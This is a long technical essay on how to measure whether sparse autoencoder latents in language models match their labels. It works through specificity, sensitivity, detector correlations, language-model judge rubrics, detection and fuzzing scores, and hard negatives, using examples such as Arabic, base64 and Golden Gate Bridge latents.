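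The detector can also be wrong. Correlation treats its two variables alike, so an error in the detector lowers the score just as an error in the latent does. Scoring specificity and sensitivity separately would not solve this. If the detector rejects real instances, the latent's correct firings on them look false, and if it accepts too much, the latent looks as if it missed instances when it was right not to fire. Finding out which one is wrong requires reading the tokens on which they disagree.

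### What lies behind the other correlations

The correlations for the four latents range from 0.38 to 0.80. The table also gives each latent's correlation with its closest counterpart in a second model, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same data from a different random start.

| Latent | Correlation with detector | Correlation with counterpart | Known sources of disagreement with the detector |
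|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (A/1/2937) | 0.80 | 0.92 | Detector rejects spaces, punctuation and missing bases |
| Arabic (A/1/3450) | 0.74 | 0.91 | Latent is silent on "al-" and first bytes; some weak firings fall outside Arabic |
| Hebrew (A/1/416) | 0.55 | 0.92 | Latent is silent on some first bytes and fires weakly on other scripts; detector rejects spaces and punctuation |
| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | 0.85 | Detector accepts hexadecimal; latent is silent on single digits |

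Most disagreements between the DNA latent and its detector are the detector's errors. All ten random examples with an activation above 6.0 were DNA sequences. At lower activations the detector often did not flag text on which the latent fired, so Bricken and colleagues read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements, the text was DNA. Some of these sequences contained spaces, which the detector can't handle.

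The DNA latent fires on the characters "'-" in the string "5'-TCT", before any of the sequence has appeared. Biologists write 5' to mark one end of a DNA strand. Setting the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the firing is useful. It is a false firing if the label is "DNA sequence" and a correct one if the label is "DNA letters come next". In a one-layer model, any latent can be given the second kind of label, because each latent acts directly on the prediction of the next token.

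In one example of DNA text, the detector fired one token before the latent did. Bricken and colleagues observe that the latent may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, so its sensitivity depends on sequence length. If it always started on the third token, it would miss half of a four-token sequence and 2% of a hundred-token one. They found no other latent devoted to DNA, and this is the only latent active by the end of a long sequence.

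The Hebrew latent fires on some spaces and punctuation that the detector counts as foreign. It also fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts, and these firings are real errors under the label "Hebrew script". The latent misses the first bytes of letters, which for most Hebrew letters are \xd7. A companion latent, A/1/1016, fires on that byte and predicts the bytes that can complete the letter. Bricken and colleagues say that this may account for some of the lost sensitivity.

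Split letters can't account for all of the low correlation. If the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter in two and the latent fired only on the second half, its sensitivity would be 50%. With no other errors and equally strong firings, the correlation would still be 0.71. The rest of the drop to 0.55 would have to come from uneven activations, the weak firings on other scripts, and the detector's treatment of spaces.

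The base64 latent has the lowest correlation, although its firings look quite specific to base64. Bricken and colleagues mostly attribute the low correlation to the breadth of the detector, which accepts hexadecimal strings, for example, even though these have a latent of their own, A/1/3817. The detector would have to be very broad to be the only cause. If the latent fired equally strongly on every token of true base64 and on nothing else, a correlation of 0.38 with a yes-or-no detector would require the detector to accept about six tokens of other text for every token of base64. If the activations were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, about four would be enough. That is possible, since long hexadecimal codes are common in computer files and the detector also accepts some ordinary names.

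But the latent also misses true base64, since it fires mainly on letters. Two other latents also represent base64. A/1/2364 fires mainly on single digits. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit, and this latent gives digits much less weight as the next token. A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The first clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The strings that activate A/1/1544 most strongly contain stretches that decode to readable characters, while those for the other two latents don't.

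If A/1/2357 fired on 60% of true base64 tokens, with evenly spread activations, the correlation would fall to 0.38 if the detector accepted only about two tokens of other text per base64 token. So the 0.38 can come from a very broad detector and a latent that fires on nearly all base64 tokens, or from a moderately broad detector and a latent that misses many of them. One could distinguish these cases by dropping every token that scores higher as hexadecimal than as base64, then counting how many of the remaining tokens activate any of the three base64 latents.

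### Comparison with neurons and with a second model

Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the SAE had merely picked out neurons that were already specific to one feature. For Arabic, they searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 top examples and found only one. Of that neuron's 20 examples, one was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The Arabic latent's decoder vector is spread over many neurons. By absolute value, its three largest coefficients are all negative, and 27 are at least 0.1.

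A search of top examples would miss a neuron that fires only weakly on Arabic, so the researchers also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent's over about 40 million tokens. The best match was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of languages other than English, with Arabic making up a small part. It is also the closest match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of only 0.1. The researchers think this sharing makes sense because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so one neuron can respond to several languages without much confusion. Even if neuron 489 fires on most Arabic text, it would be nearly useless as a detector of Arabic, because almost everything it fires on is something else.

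The other neurons are similar. DNA makes up only a tiny share of the examples that activate neuron 67, the best match for the DNA latent. Neuron 470, the best match for the base64 latent, has a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

The Hebrew latent correlates at 0.55 with its detector but at 0.92 with its counterpart in the second model, and the base64 latent at 0.38 and 0.85. If either latent fired largely at random within its concept, a latent from a separately trained model could hardly match it so well, so its failures to fire must be mostly systematic. The comparison slightly favours the counterparts, because their activations vary in strength as the latents' do, while the detector's output is binary. It also doesn't show that the label is right. Both SAEs have the same size and learned from the same kind of text, so they may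 have divided base64 in the same way, and both base64 latents may fail to fire on its digits.

### Limits of the four cases

Bricken and colleagues chose these four latents for ease of analysis from the roughly 3,600 left after excluding those that never or almost never fire. Testing the most active latent for each concept also favours high sensitivity. If they had chosen A/1/2364 for base64, it would have missed nearly all the letters.

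The model is also far simpler than those in ordinary use. The researchers chose a single layer partly because latents then have a nearly linear effect on the output. They acknowledge that this might make their results less likely to apply to deeper models, but are somewhat reassured that others have found interpretable latents in models with several layers.

Larger models do have latents with similar labels. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with labels written by language models, lists one in Google's Gemma 2 2B as "Arabic script characters", but a label alone is little evidence of specificity or sensitivity. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a latent in the older model GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label describes mixed characters and symbols that may indicate a character encoding problem, while GPT-4o mini's is "Arabic characters". Arabic letters that the tokenizer has cut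 into bytes might well look like an encoding problem. Running the Arabic detector on the latent's firings would show which label fits better and would take very little compute.

The researchers gave sensitivity less attention than specificity because a latent confined to one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. This argument is sound for strong firings but weaker for the Arabic latent's faintest firings. The detector classifies three quarters of those as outside Arabic, but its yes-or-no output doesn't show whether the tokens are related to Arabic.

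Specificity also does not settle how finely to divide a concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The base64 latents show why the second criterion matters. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent seems to fire on every base64 token, so it would do well on both specificity and sensitivity. The SAE with 4,096 latents replaces it with three that make different predictions, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Each of these narrower latents may be as specific as the original, but their sensitivity under the label "base64" will tend to fall as the dictionary grows.

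## Specificity judged by a language model, and the problem of weak activations

Templeton and colleagues could not use character detectors for most of the latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because no set of tokens corresponds to sarcasm or to errors in code. Even for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, a search for the English name would wrongly count some firings as false, because the label also covers descriptions of the bridge and mentions of it in other languages. They therefore had a language model rate how well each passage matched the label, having found that newer models did this more accurately than older ones.

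### A rubric from 0 to 3

*Scaling Monosemanticity* sampled roughly 1,000 activations of each latent from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same generation as Sonnet, then scored how well the label fitted the highlighted text in each passage.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with internet text in general |
| 1 | The concept relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
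| 2 | The concept relates loosely to the highlighted text, or relates to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Templeton and colleagues plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation, and checked some of the scores by hand. Each score reflects both how closely the text relates to the label and how near the related text is to the token. A comma two sentences after a mention of the bridge could therefore get a 1, and so could a token with a faint thematic link to bridges. Calculating a single specificity figure requires deciding which scores count as correct, and the figure can change a lot depending on whether a 2 is counted.

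The researchers applied the rubric to four latents, two from the SAE with 34 million latents and two from the SAE with one million. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The brain sciences latent fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, as well as psychology, cognitive science and related philosophy. The tourist attraction latent responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The transit latent also responds to wormholes. For all four, Opus judged the strong activations highly consistent with the label.

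Templeton and colleagues picked these four latents because their labels are straightforward, and say that they are not representative. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen latents and to neurons from the preceding layer, and found that the latents were significantly more specific. This shows that a typical latent is more specific than a typical neuron, but not that it is as specific as the four. Opus saw only text on which a latent fired, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a latent failed to fire on other text that fits its label. For sensitivity, they did only a basic check, which found that the bridge latent fired on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in several languages.

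### Five explanations for the weak firings

All four latents become less specific as their activation weakens, just as the share of Arabic among the Arabic latent's firings drops from 98% to 25%. Templeton and colleagues list five possible explanations without choosing among them. Each explanation predicts something different about the weak firings that don't fit the label.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
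|---|---|
| Activation expresses how confident the model is that the concept is present | Weak firings fall on ambiguous text, and the concept turns out to be present more often as activation rises |
| The latent responds weakly to related ideas | Weak firings fall on text that is clearly about something similar, and get weaker as the similarity decreases |
| The SAE separates concepts imperfectly | Another SAE trained on the same model has similar strong firings but different weak ones |
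| Concepts interfere with each other inside the model | Weak firings occur where an unrelated concept with an overlapping direction is strongly active, and other SAEs show them too |
| The label is slightly wrong | A label rewritten to cover the weak examples scores better on new weak firings and no worse on strong ones |

To tell whether a weak firing reflects Sonnet's uncertainty or a response to related ideas, a tester should cut each passage off at the firing token. Sonnet has read only the text up to that point, but a judge that sees the whole passage knows how it continues. After "We drove north out of San Francisco across the", a weak firing is a reasonable guess that the Golden Gate Bridge comes next, even if the next words are about another bridge. After "the ferry to Alcatraz", there is little to be unsure about, so a weak firing would suggest that the latent responds to related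 ideas.

Interference can be tested with the SAE's own weights. If another latent *j* is active, its part of the model's activations adds

$$f_j(x)\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$$

to the input of latent *i*. With an overlap of 0.05 between the two vectors, a latent firing at 40 would add 2, which might be enough to push latent *i* above zero. A tester could subtract latent *j*'s part from the activations and run the encoder again. If the bridge latent then goes silent, and latent *j* represents something like cooking, the firing was interference. If latent *j* represents San Francisco, the result is also what the related-ideas explanation predicts.

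There is some evidence that the SAE causes part of the problem. In an informal update from June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared standard SAEs with two newer designs, TopK and Gated. They rated 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference. But they had to leave out the weakest activations, because these looked so different in the newer designs that the raters would have recognised the designs. How an SAE is trained also has an effect. *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes a method that preserves the continuity of the training text, and reports a clean gap between active and inactive states where the usual method often gave cluttered activations near zero. In Bricken and colleagues' second model, the counterpart of the Arabic latent was more specific than the original at activations between 0 and 1, though both the model and the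 SAE were different.

Related ideas or a label that is too narrow explain the weak firings on other San Francisco landmarks better than a badly trained SAE does, since bad training would not obviously produce firings on those landmarks in particular. Firings that Opus scored 0 look more like interference or SAE noise. All five explanations can be true of the same latent, so it makes more sense to explain each firing separately than to pick one explanation for the whole chart.

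### Most firings are not about the bridge

In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI (2024) worries that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" creates a false sense of security. By AIZI's reading of the published chart, the name is a good description of the latent only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of its firings (estimated by eye). On the median firing, the bridge is "irrelevant" by the rubric in *Scaling Monosemanticity* itself.

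AIZI also criticises how the paper presents its examples. They come from evenly spaced bands of activation, so a band with very few of the firings gets as much space as a band with most of them. AIZI suggests printing each band's share of the firings next to its examples.

The objection is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' claim that strong firings are specific, and weak firings can still carry information. References to the bridge must be rarer than Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens, so even a specificity of 10% would be at least 75 times the base rate. But if someone used the latent as an alarm, nine out of ten alarms would be false. AIZI makes this point about Sonnet's "code error" latent. Researchers can hold such a latent at a high value to change what the model writes, but a rule that shuts the model down whenever the latent fires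 would stop it far too often, and a higher threshold would miss real errors.

### Thresholds and weighting in an invented example

Suppose a latent labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires 1,000 times in a sample with 125 references to the bridge, and misses 25 of those references. The table gives activations as fractions of the latent's maximum.

| Activation | Average activation | Firings | On the bridge | Specificity |
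|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.7 | 50 | 48 | 96% |

Overall, 10% of the firings are on the bridge, although the strongest ones almost always are. One reader, commenting under *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, proposed weighting each firing by its activation:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on the concept}}{\text{sum of all activations}}$$

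If every firing has its band's average activation, this gives 48/130, or 37%. Squaring the activations first, as a Pearson correlation in effect does, raises the figure to 67%. The second table shows the results of setting every activation below a threshold to zero.

| Threshold | Firings left | Specificity | Weighted specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 37% | 80% | 0.18 |
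| 0.1 | 300 | 31% | 50% | 74% | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 73% | 79% | 58% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 96% | 96% | 38% | 0.55 |

The first cut removes 700 firings, only 7 of them correct, and triples the specificity. The later cuts do more harm, because a growing share of the firings they remove are correct. At a threshold of half the maximum, the latent misses 77 of the 125 references. Another comment under AIZI's post suggests this threshold for people who just want to see what the model is "strongly thinking about". Missing that many references may be acceptable for browsing latents, but not for an alarm.

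A threshold set as a fraction of the maximum activation also depends on the size of the sample used to find that maximum. Adding text to the sample can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the same fraction may remove more firings in a larger corpus.

### Whether the weak firings can be ignored

The case for weighting or cutting rests on the claim that strong activations have the most effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues concede that they have only heuristic arguments for this in models with more than one layer. If the effect is roughly proportional to activation, the 37% in the example is a better summary than the 10%, but most of the latent's effect would still come from text that isn't about the bridge.

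Weak activations seem to contribute little to the reconstruction, since Templeton and colleagues could round them down to zero without harming it much. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a post about SAEs for a very small language model, reports better reconstruction with fewer active latents after dropping the weakest ones, though a new sparsity penalty accounts for some of the improvement. The commenter who proposed the weighting reports that removing small activations hurts the model's predictions, but less than removing large ones does. The commenter adds that weak activations are a real gap for anyone trying to work out how latents combine in a computation, since a label that holds only at high activation doesn't explain what a low one contributes.

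Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set latents to zero one at a time to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues call the prompt somewhat cherry-picked. More importantly, the experiment compares different latents, and a latent that ranks 70th on a prompt may still be firing strongly compared with its own usual activation. The result is a reason not to rank latents by activation, but it does little to undermine the claim about strong firings because it provides little evidence about the weak firings of any one latent.

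Newer SAE designs, such as JumpReLU, build the threshold into training. Gated SAEs, developed by Kramár, Shah, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the activations. Such designs can have fewer weak firings, which complicates comparisons. Anthropic's team found that TopK and Gated SAEs did as well in automated scoring as a standard SAE that was much worse at reconstruction, but noted that the scoring task might be easier with fewer weak activations.

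### How far to trust the judge

If the judge wrongly accepts a share *α* of the unrelated firings and wrongly rejects a share *β* of the correct ones, a true specificity *s* comes out as

$$s_{\text{measured}} = s\,(1 - \beta) + (1 - s)\,\alpha$$

If both error rates were 5%, the weakest band in the invented example would score 6% instead of 1%, and the strongest 91% instead of 96%. Constant error rates therefore flatten the curve and could not by themselves create the drop that Templeton and colleagues found. But a judge's error rates probably vary with activation strength. A strong firing on the words "Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to score, but a strict judge could give a 0 to a weak firing of the transit latent on instructions about through-holes, while a lenient judge could give it a 2.

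Templeton and colleagues don't give an error rate for Opus. More recent studies have compared newer judges with people, mostly on related tasks. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted where 30 latents would fire, and GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time, though the correlation between the human and machine scores was only 0.74. Chance agreement can inflate a raw match rate. If a latent is inactive on 90% of the passages, two raters who guess at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time. *RouterInterp* (2026) corrects for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, and found that a language model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the study was small and could easily miss a moderate difference. It also concerned the experts in a mixture-of-experts model (parts of the network that process only some tokens) rather than SAE latents.

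Language model judges look more accurate when the criterion for agreeing with humans is looser. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's interpretability scores were less than 2 points from human scores for most of 100 latents. With that margin on a rubric from 0 to 3, a judge and a human would count as agreeing even if one chose "cleanly identifies" and the other chose "loosely related."

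Two judges can also disagree about the same label. *From Input to Output* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rescore labels for 250 latents that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already scored, using the same evidence and rules. The two judges agreed on whether a label passed in 87.1% of cases on one score and 80.4% on another. Both scores involve a latent's effect on the model's output, so these figures don't give an error rate for specificity, but they show that changing the judge can change whether a label passes.

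The choice of passages can matter even when the judge stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested a score called purity, which resembles the Opus rubric. A language model marks passages 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit a label, and purity is high if the passages that fit also have the highest activations. On SAEs for two language models, the random draw of passages accounted for 67% and 62% of the variance in purity. A latent's score on one draw did not predict its score on a new one. Rewording the label had much less effect. Average scores were stable under most of the changes, so purity may still work for comparing large groups of latents, but one latent's score from a single draw is not reliable.

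Using roughly 1,000 firings per latent should make the Opus scores steadier, although the firings are spread over the whole range of activation. In the invented example, the standard error from sampling alone would be 7 points for the band at 50% and about 3 points for the band at 96%. A new sample could therefore shift the middle of the curve noticeably, but it would not remove the drop from 96% to 1%.

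## Scoring a label on texts where the latent fires and texts where it does not

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces two tests, detection and fuzzing, that use both passages on which a latent fired and passages on which it did not. The Opus rubric uses only the first kind. In the new tests, a label has to fit the passages that activate the latent and not fit the others, which in principle tests both claims that a label makes.

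### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge receives the label and five short passages in shuffled order, with no indication of which ones activated the latent. It returns a 1 for each passage it classifies as matching the label and a 0 for the rest. In the paper's main experiments, each latent gets 100 passages on which it fired, ten from each tenth of its activations, and 100 on which it didn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

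Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token is an example of the label. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent, and in others they are different tokens. For a label about American football positions, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" is not.

Fuzzing and detection scores sometimes differ. One latent, with a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It fires on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". A judge that sees a mark around "is" can confirm that it is such a verb. But these verbs are common, and the label leaves out the context in which the latent fires on them, so without the marks the judge could not tell which passages had activated it.

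Fuzzing has a weakness too, because the judge never has to account for the unmarked tokens. Another latent's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, an older method in which the judge predicts the activation on every token. The latent fires on only part of each address, and the judge in simulation had to work out which part. In fuzzing, the parts where the latent doesn't fire don't lower the score, even though the label seems to cover them.

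The main advantage of detection and fuzzing is that they cost less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent, the paper estimates a cost of $588 per 100,000 latents for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. For an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned to latents at random scored 0.51 on both.

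A good score is evidence that the label is accurate, but much weaker evidence that the SAE has learned anything about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines whose latents keep random directions or activation patterns. The baselines scored 0.87 on this kind of test, and the trained SAEs scored 0.90.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, uses a smaller version of detection. GPT-4o mini judges 14 passages per latent. Ten are random, two are the latent's strongest, and two come from a draw that favours strong activations. The score is accuracy, so if none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that rejected all 14 would score 71%. Each wrong answer lowers the score by 7 points. Averaging over 1,000 latents smooths out this coarseness when comparing SAEs, but not in the score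 for a particular latent. Even the averages may be less steady than they look. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two other SAEBench metrics should not be used, and that the remaining ones vary more between random seeds and separate SAEs less well than researchers had assumed.

### What a half-and-half sample hides

Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of passages, and its label fits 90% of those and 1% of the rest. In a million passages, the label would fit 900 of the 1,000 where the latent fires and 9,990 of the 999,000 where it does not.

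| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Latent silent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The latent's specificity is 90%, meaning that 90% of the passages it fires on fit the label. Its sensitivity is only about 8%, because it fires on 900 of the 10,890 passages that fit the label. In a detection test with 100 firing and 100 silent passages, an accurate judge would be right on about 90 of the firing passages and 99 of the silent ones, for a score of 94.5%. About 91 passages in that sample would fit the label, and the latent would have fired on 90 of them, so computing sensitivity directly from the sample would give about 99%.

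The sample is misleading because each firing passage in it stands for 10 in the corpus, while each silent passage stands for 9,990. To correct for this, let *q* be the share of all passages on which the latent fires, *t* the share of firing passages that the label fits, and *f* the share of silent passages that it fits:

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1 - q)\,f}$$

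When *q* is small, sensitivity depends almost entirely on *f*, but *f* barely affects the detection score. If the label fitted only 0.01% of silent passages instead of 1%, sensitivity would rise from 8% to 90%, while the detection score would rise from 94.5% to 95%.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a firing rate of 0.1% is not an extreme choice.

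In theory, a tester could use the formula to calculate sensitivity from an ordinary detection run, but *f* is very hard to measure this way. In the example, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 silent passages fits the label. If none does, *f* could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would put sensitivity at 3%. Sensitivity reaches 50% only if *f* is as low as about 0.09%, and ruling out a higher value takes around 3,300 silent passages with no matches. The judge would also have to be nearly perfect, since a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of silent passages would produce the same table for a label that fits none of them. Judging the whole million would cost about $59 per latent at the paper's prices for Llama, or $5.9 million for 100,000 latents.

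Random passages where the latent does not fire do expose a label that fits a large share of ordinary text. The paper describes a latent whose strongest examples are about food, often leftovers. A label written from those examples scored 0.89 on detection. A label written from a random sample of the latent's firings described tokens near prepositions, articles and possessive words. It scored 0.54, because nearly any English passage fits it.

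*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two Neuronpedia labels that are too broad for their latents. The first is third-person singular verbs, but the latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Most passages contain a third-person singular verb, so a balanced sample should be enough to reject the label. The second is web development instructions, but the latent is specific to the programming language Dart. If one passage in a hundred is about web development, this label would lose only half a point, like the label in the table. However, the latent did not fire at all on texts that a language model wrote to match the label.

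### Why specificity or sensitivity alone must fail

On a balanced sample, detection accuracy equals balanced accuracy, one of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested with their two checks. One check removes half of a correct concept's instances, and the other doubles their number by adding false ones. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each check. The table shows some of the results for real units, averaged over vision and language models.

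| Measure | Units whose score fell when the concept lost half its instances | Units whose score fell when the concept doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, representative sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

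The first two measures fail because of how they are defined. Adding instances to a concept can't make a correct firing false or change how often the unit fires, so specificity can only rise or stay the same, and it reaches 100% for a label that fits everything. Removing a random half of the instances also removes about half of the correct firings, so sensitivity stays roughly the same. A label that fits only one passage has a sensitivity of 100% if the unit fires on that passage.

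Balanced accuracy does fall when a label covers extra instances, but it falls less the rarer the concept is. If a label that matches a unit's firings perfectly is widened to fit twice as many passages, it fits a share *q*/(1 − *q*) of the silent passages, and balanced accuracy falls by half that share. The fall is 12.5 points for a unit that fires on 20% of inputs, but only 0.05 points for a latent that fires on 0.1%, which is too small for the check to count. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that all the measures except specificity could detect the extra instances when units fired on more than 10% of inputs.

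Scoring detection by AUC instead of accuracy, as van der Ben and colleagues did for detection and fuzzing, does not solve the problem. AUC is the probability that the judge rates a random firing passage higher than a random silent one, with ties counting as half. If the judge answers only 0 or 1, AUC equals balanced accuracy. The over-broad label in the example therefore gets an AUC of 0.945 but an F1 of 0.15 over the million passages.

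Yes-or-no answers also ignore how strongly a latent fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* defends them on the ground that a latent is so seldom active that predicting its average activation whenever it fires, and zero otherwise, could capture most of its variance. That holds if the differences between firings are small compared with the difference between firing and not firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests whether scoring methods detect labels that are wrong only about activation strength. For each of 80 synthetic latents, it compares a correct label with one that is right about when the latent fires but reverses which of two scenes activates it more strongly. Methods based on yes-or-no answers or fuzzing scored the correct label higher for at most 22 of the latents. A method that predicts activation in coarse steps did so for 67, and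 the paper's own method did so for all 80.

### Silent passages that resemble the firing ones

Estimating F1 on a representative sample takes far too many judgments, so another option is to choose the passages where the latent does not fire more carefully. The unit described earlier fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but on no other "stop". Few random passages contain the word, so the label "stop" will score well in ordinary detection. A handful of hard negatives, which here are passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the unit, would be enough to show that the label is too broad.

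*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* acknowledges the problem and suggests looking for counterexamples among latents with similar decoder vectors. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead use similarity to search for sentences where the latent does not fire. They argue that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity, and report that their evaluation exposes biases in those methods. Their labels have several components, which a language model revises step by step along a tree of alternatives.

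Hard negatives can change a score greatly. In the example, suppose a search returns the 10,000 silent passages most similar to the firing ones, including 8,000 of the 9,990 that fit the label. About 80 of a random 100 of these passages would fit, so detection would drop from 94.5% to 55%. If the search returned 100,000 passages, including 9,500 that fit, the score would be about 90%. Hard-negative scores are therefore comparable only if the negatives come from the same kind of search, and none of these scores is an estimate of sensitivity.

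But a tester who records the size of the pool can calculate an upper limit on sensitivity. If the latent fires on 900 passages that fit the label, and 80% of a pool of 10,000 silent passages also fit, the latent misses at least 8,000 instances. Its sensitivity is then at most 900 out of 8,900, or about 10%. Estimating the 80% takes only 100 judgments on silent passages, and a judge that is wrong 1% of the time would barely affect the result. However, judges probably make more mistakes on near misses than on random text.

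A language model can also write the difficult cases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for latents that researchers had picked out as representing reasoning. They suspect that training an SAE for sparsity can favour latents for simple cues that accompany reasoning over latents for the reasoning itself. They insert tokens into texts to test whether the tokens alone make a latent fire. They also have a language model look for texts without reasoning on which the latent fires and texts with reasoning on which it doesn't. This search tests specificity and sensitivity separately, but it can show only that failures exist, not how common they are.

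### Tests that use examples instead of a label

All of these scores depend on the label as well as the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the labelling from the interpretability of the latent. Two tests in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) partly avoid this problem by giving the judge a latent's top examples instead of a label. Anthropic's team presents these tests as preliminary work.

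The contrastive test starts from a list of about a hundred concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only the first involves the concept. When a latent fires on only one of the two, a judge has to pick that sentence using the latent's label, so guessing scores 50%. The team wanted to measure a problem it had often seen, in which a "flower" latent, for example, fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. If both sentences mention flowers, the judge can only guess, and the score falls.

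This makes the contrastive test one of the few in which a missed instance can lower the score without anyone searching the corpus for it. However, it only includes pairs in which the latent fires on one of the sentences. If the "flower" latent fires on neither, the test excludes the pair and both missed instances go uncounted. The team also computed a version of the score that weights each pair by activation strength, which reduces the influence of weak firings.

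In the sorting test, the judge sees the top examples of two latents and one further passage, and decides which latent the passage is more likely to activate. The difficulty depends on the pair. A rough idea of either latent is enough to tell the Arabic latent from the DNA latent, but telling the Arabic latent from A/1/3134, which fires on the Arabic "al-", requires knowing which texts activate one and not the other. The team developed the test partly to see whether such closely related latents are distinguishable, but it drew pairs at random when it used the test to compare SAEs.

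Claude 3 Haiku was the judge in that comparison of six SAE designs. The newer designs did better than the standard one and about as well as each other, and the team doubted that its tests were fine enough to separate them. The team had first looked for metrics that improved along with the SAE's loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the SAEs got larger or trained for longer. Such metrics are weak evidence that a lower loss makes better latents, because a metric that did not improve with the loss would not have been chosen. Karvonen and colleagues later found that the SAEs with the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction are not reliably the best on other measures.

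### FADE's four scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, keep the label but split the evaluation into four scores. For clarity, a language model writes texts that express the label, and the tester compares the latent's activations on these with its activations on random texts from the corpus:

$$\text{clarity} = \left| P(a_{\text{written}} > a_{\text{random}}) - P(a_{\text{written}} < a_{\text{random}}) \right|$$

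This version gives ties no weight. The formula printed by Puri and colleagues counts only strict wins, so taken literally it would give a perfect clarity of 1 to a latent that never fires. With ties handled properly, if a rare latent fires on none of the random texts, its clarity is the share of written texts on which it fires. This is its sensitivity on text that a language model generated as typical of the label.

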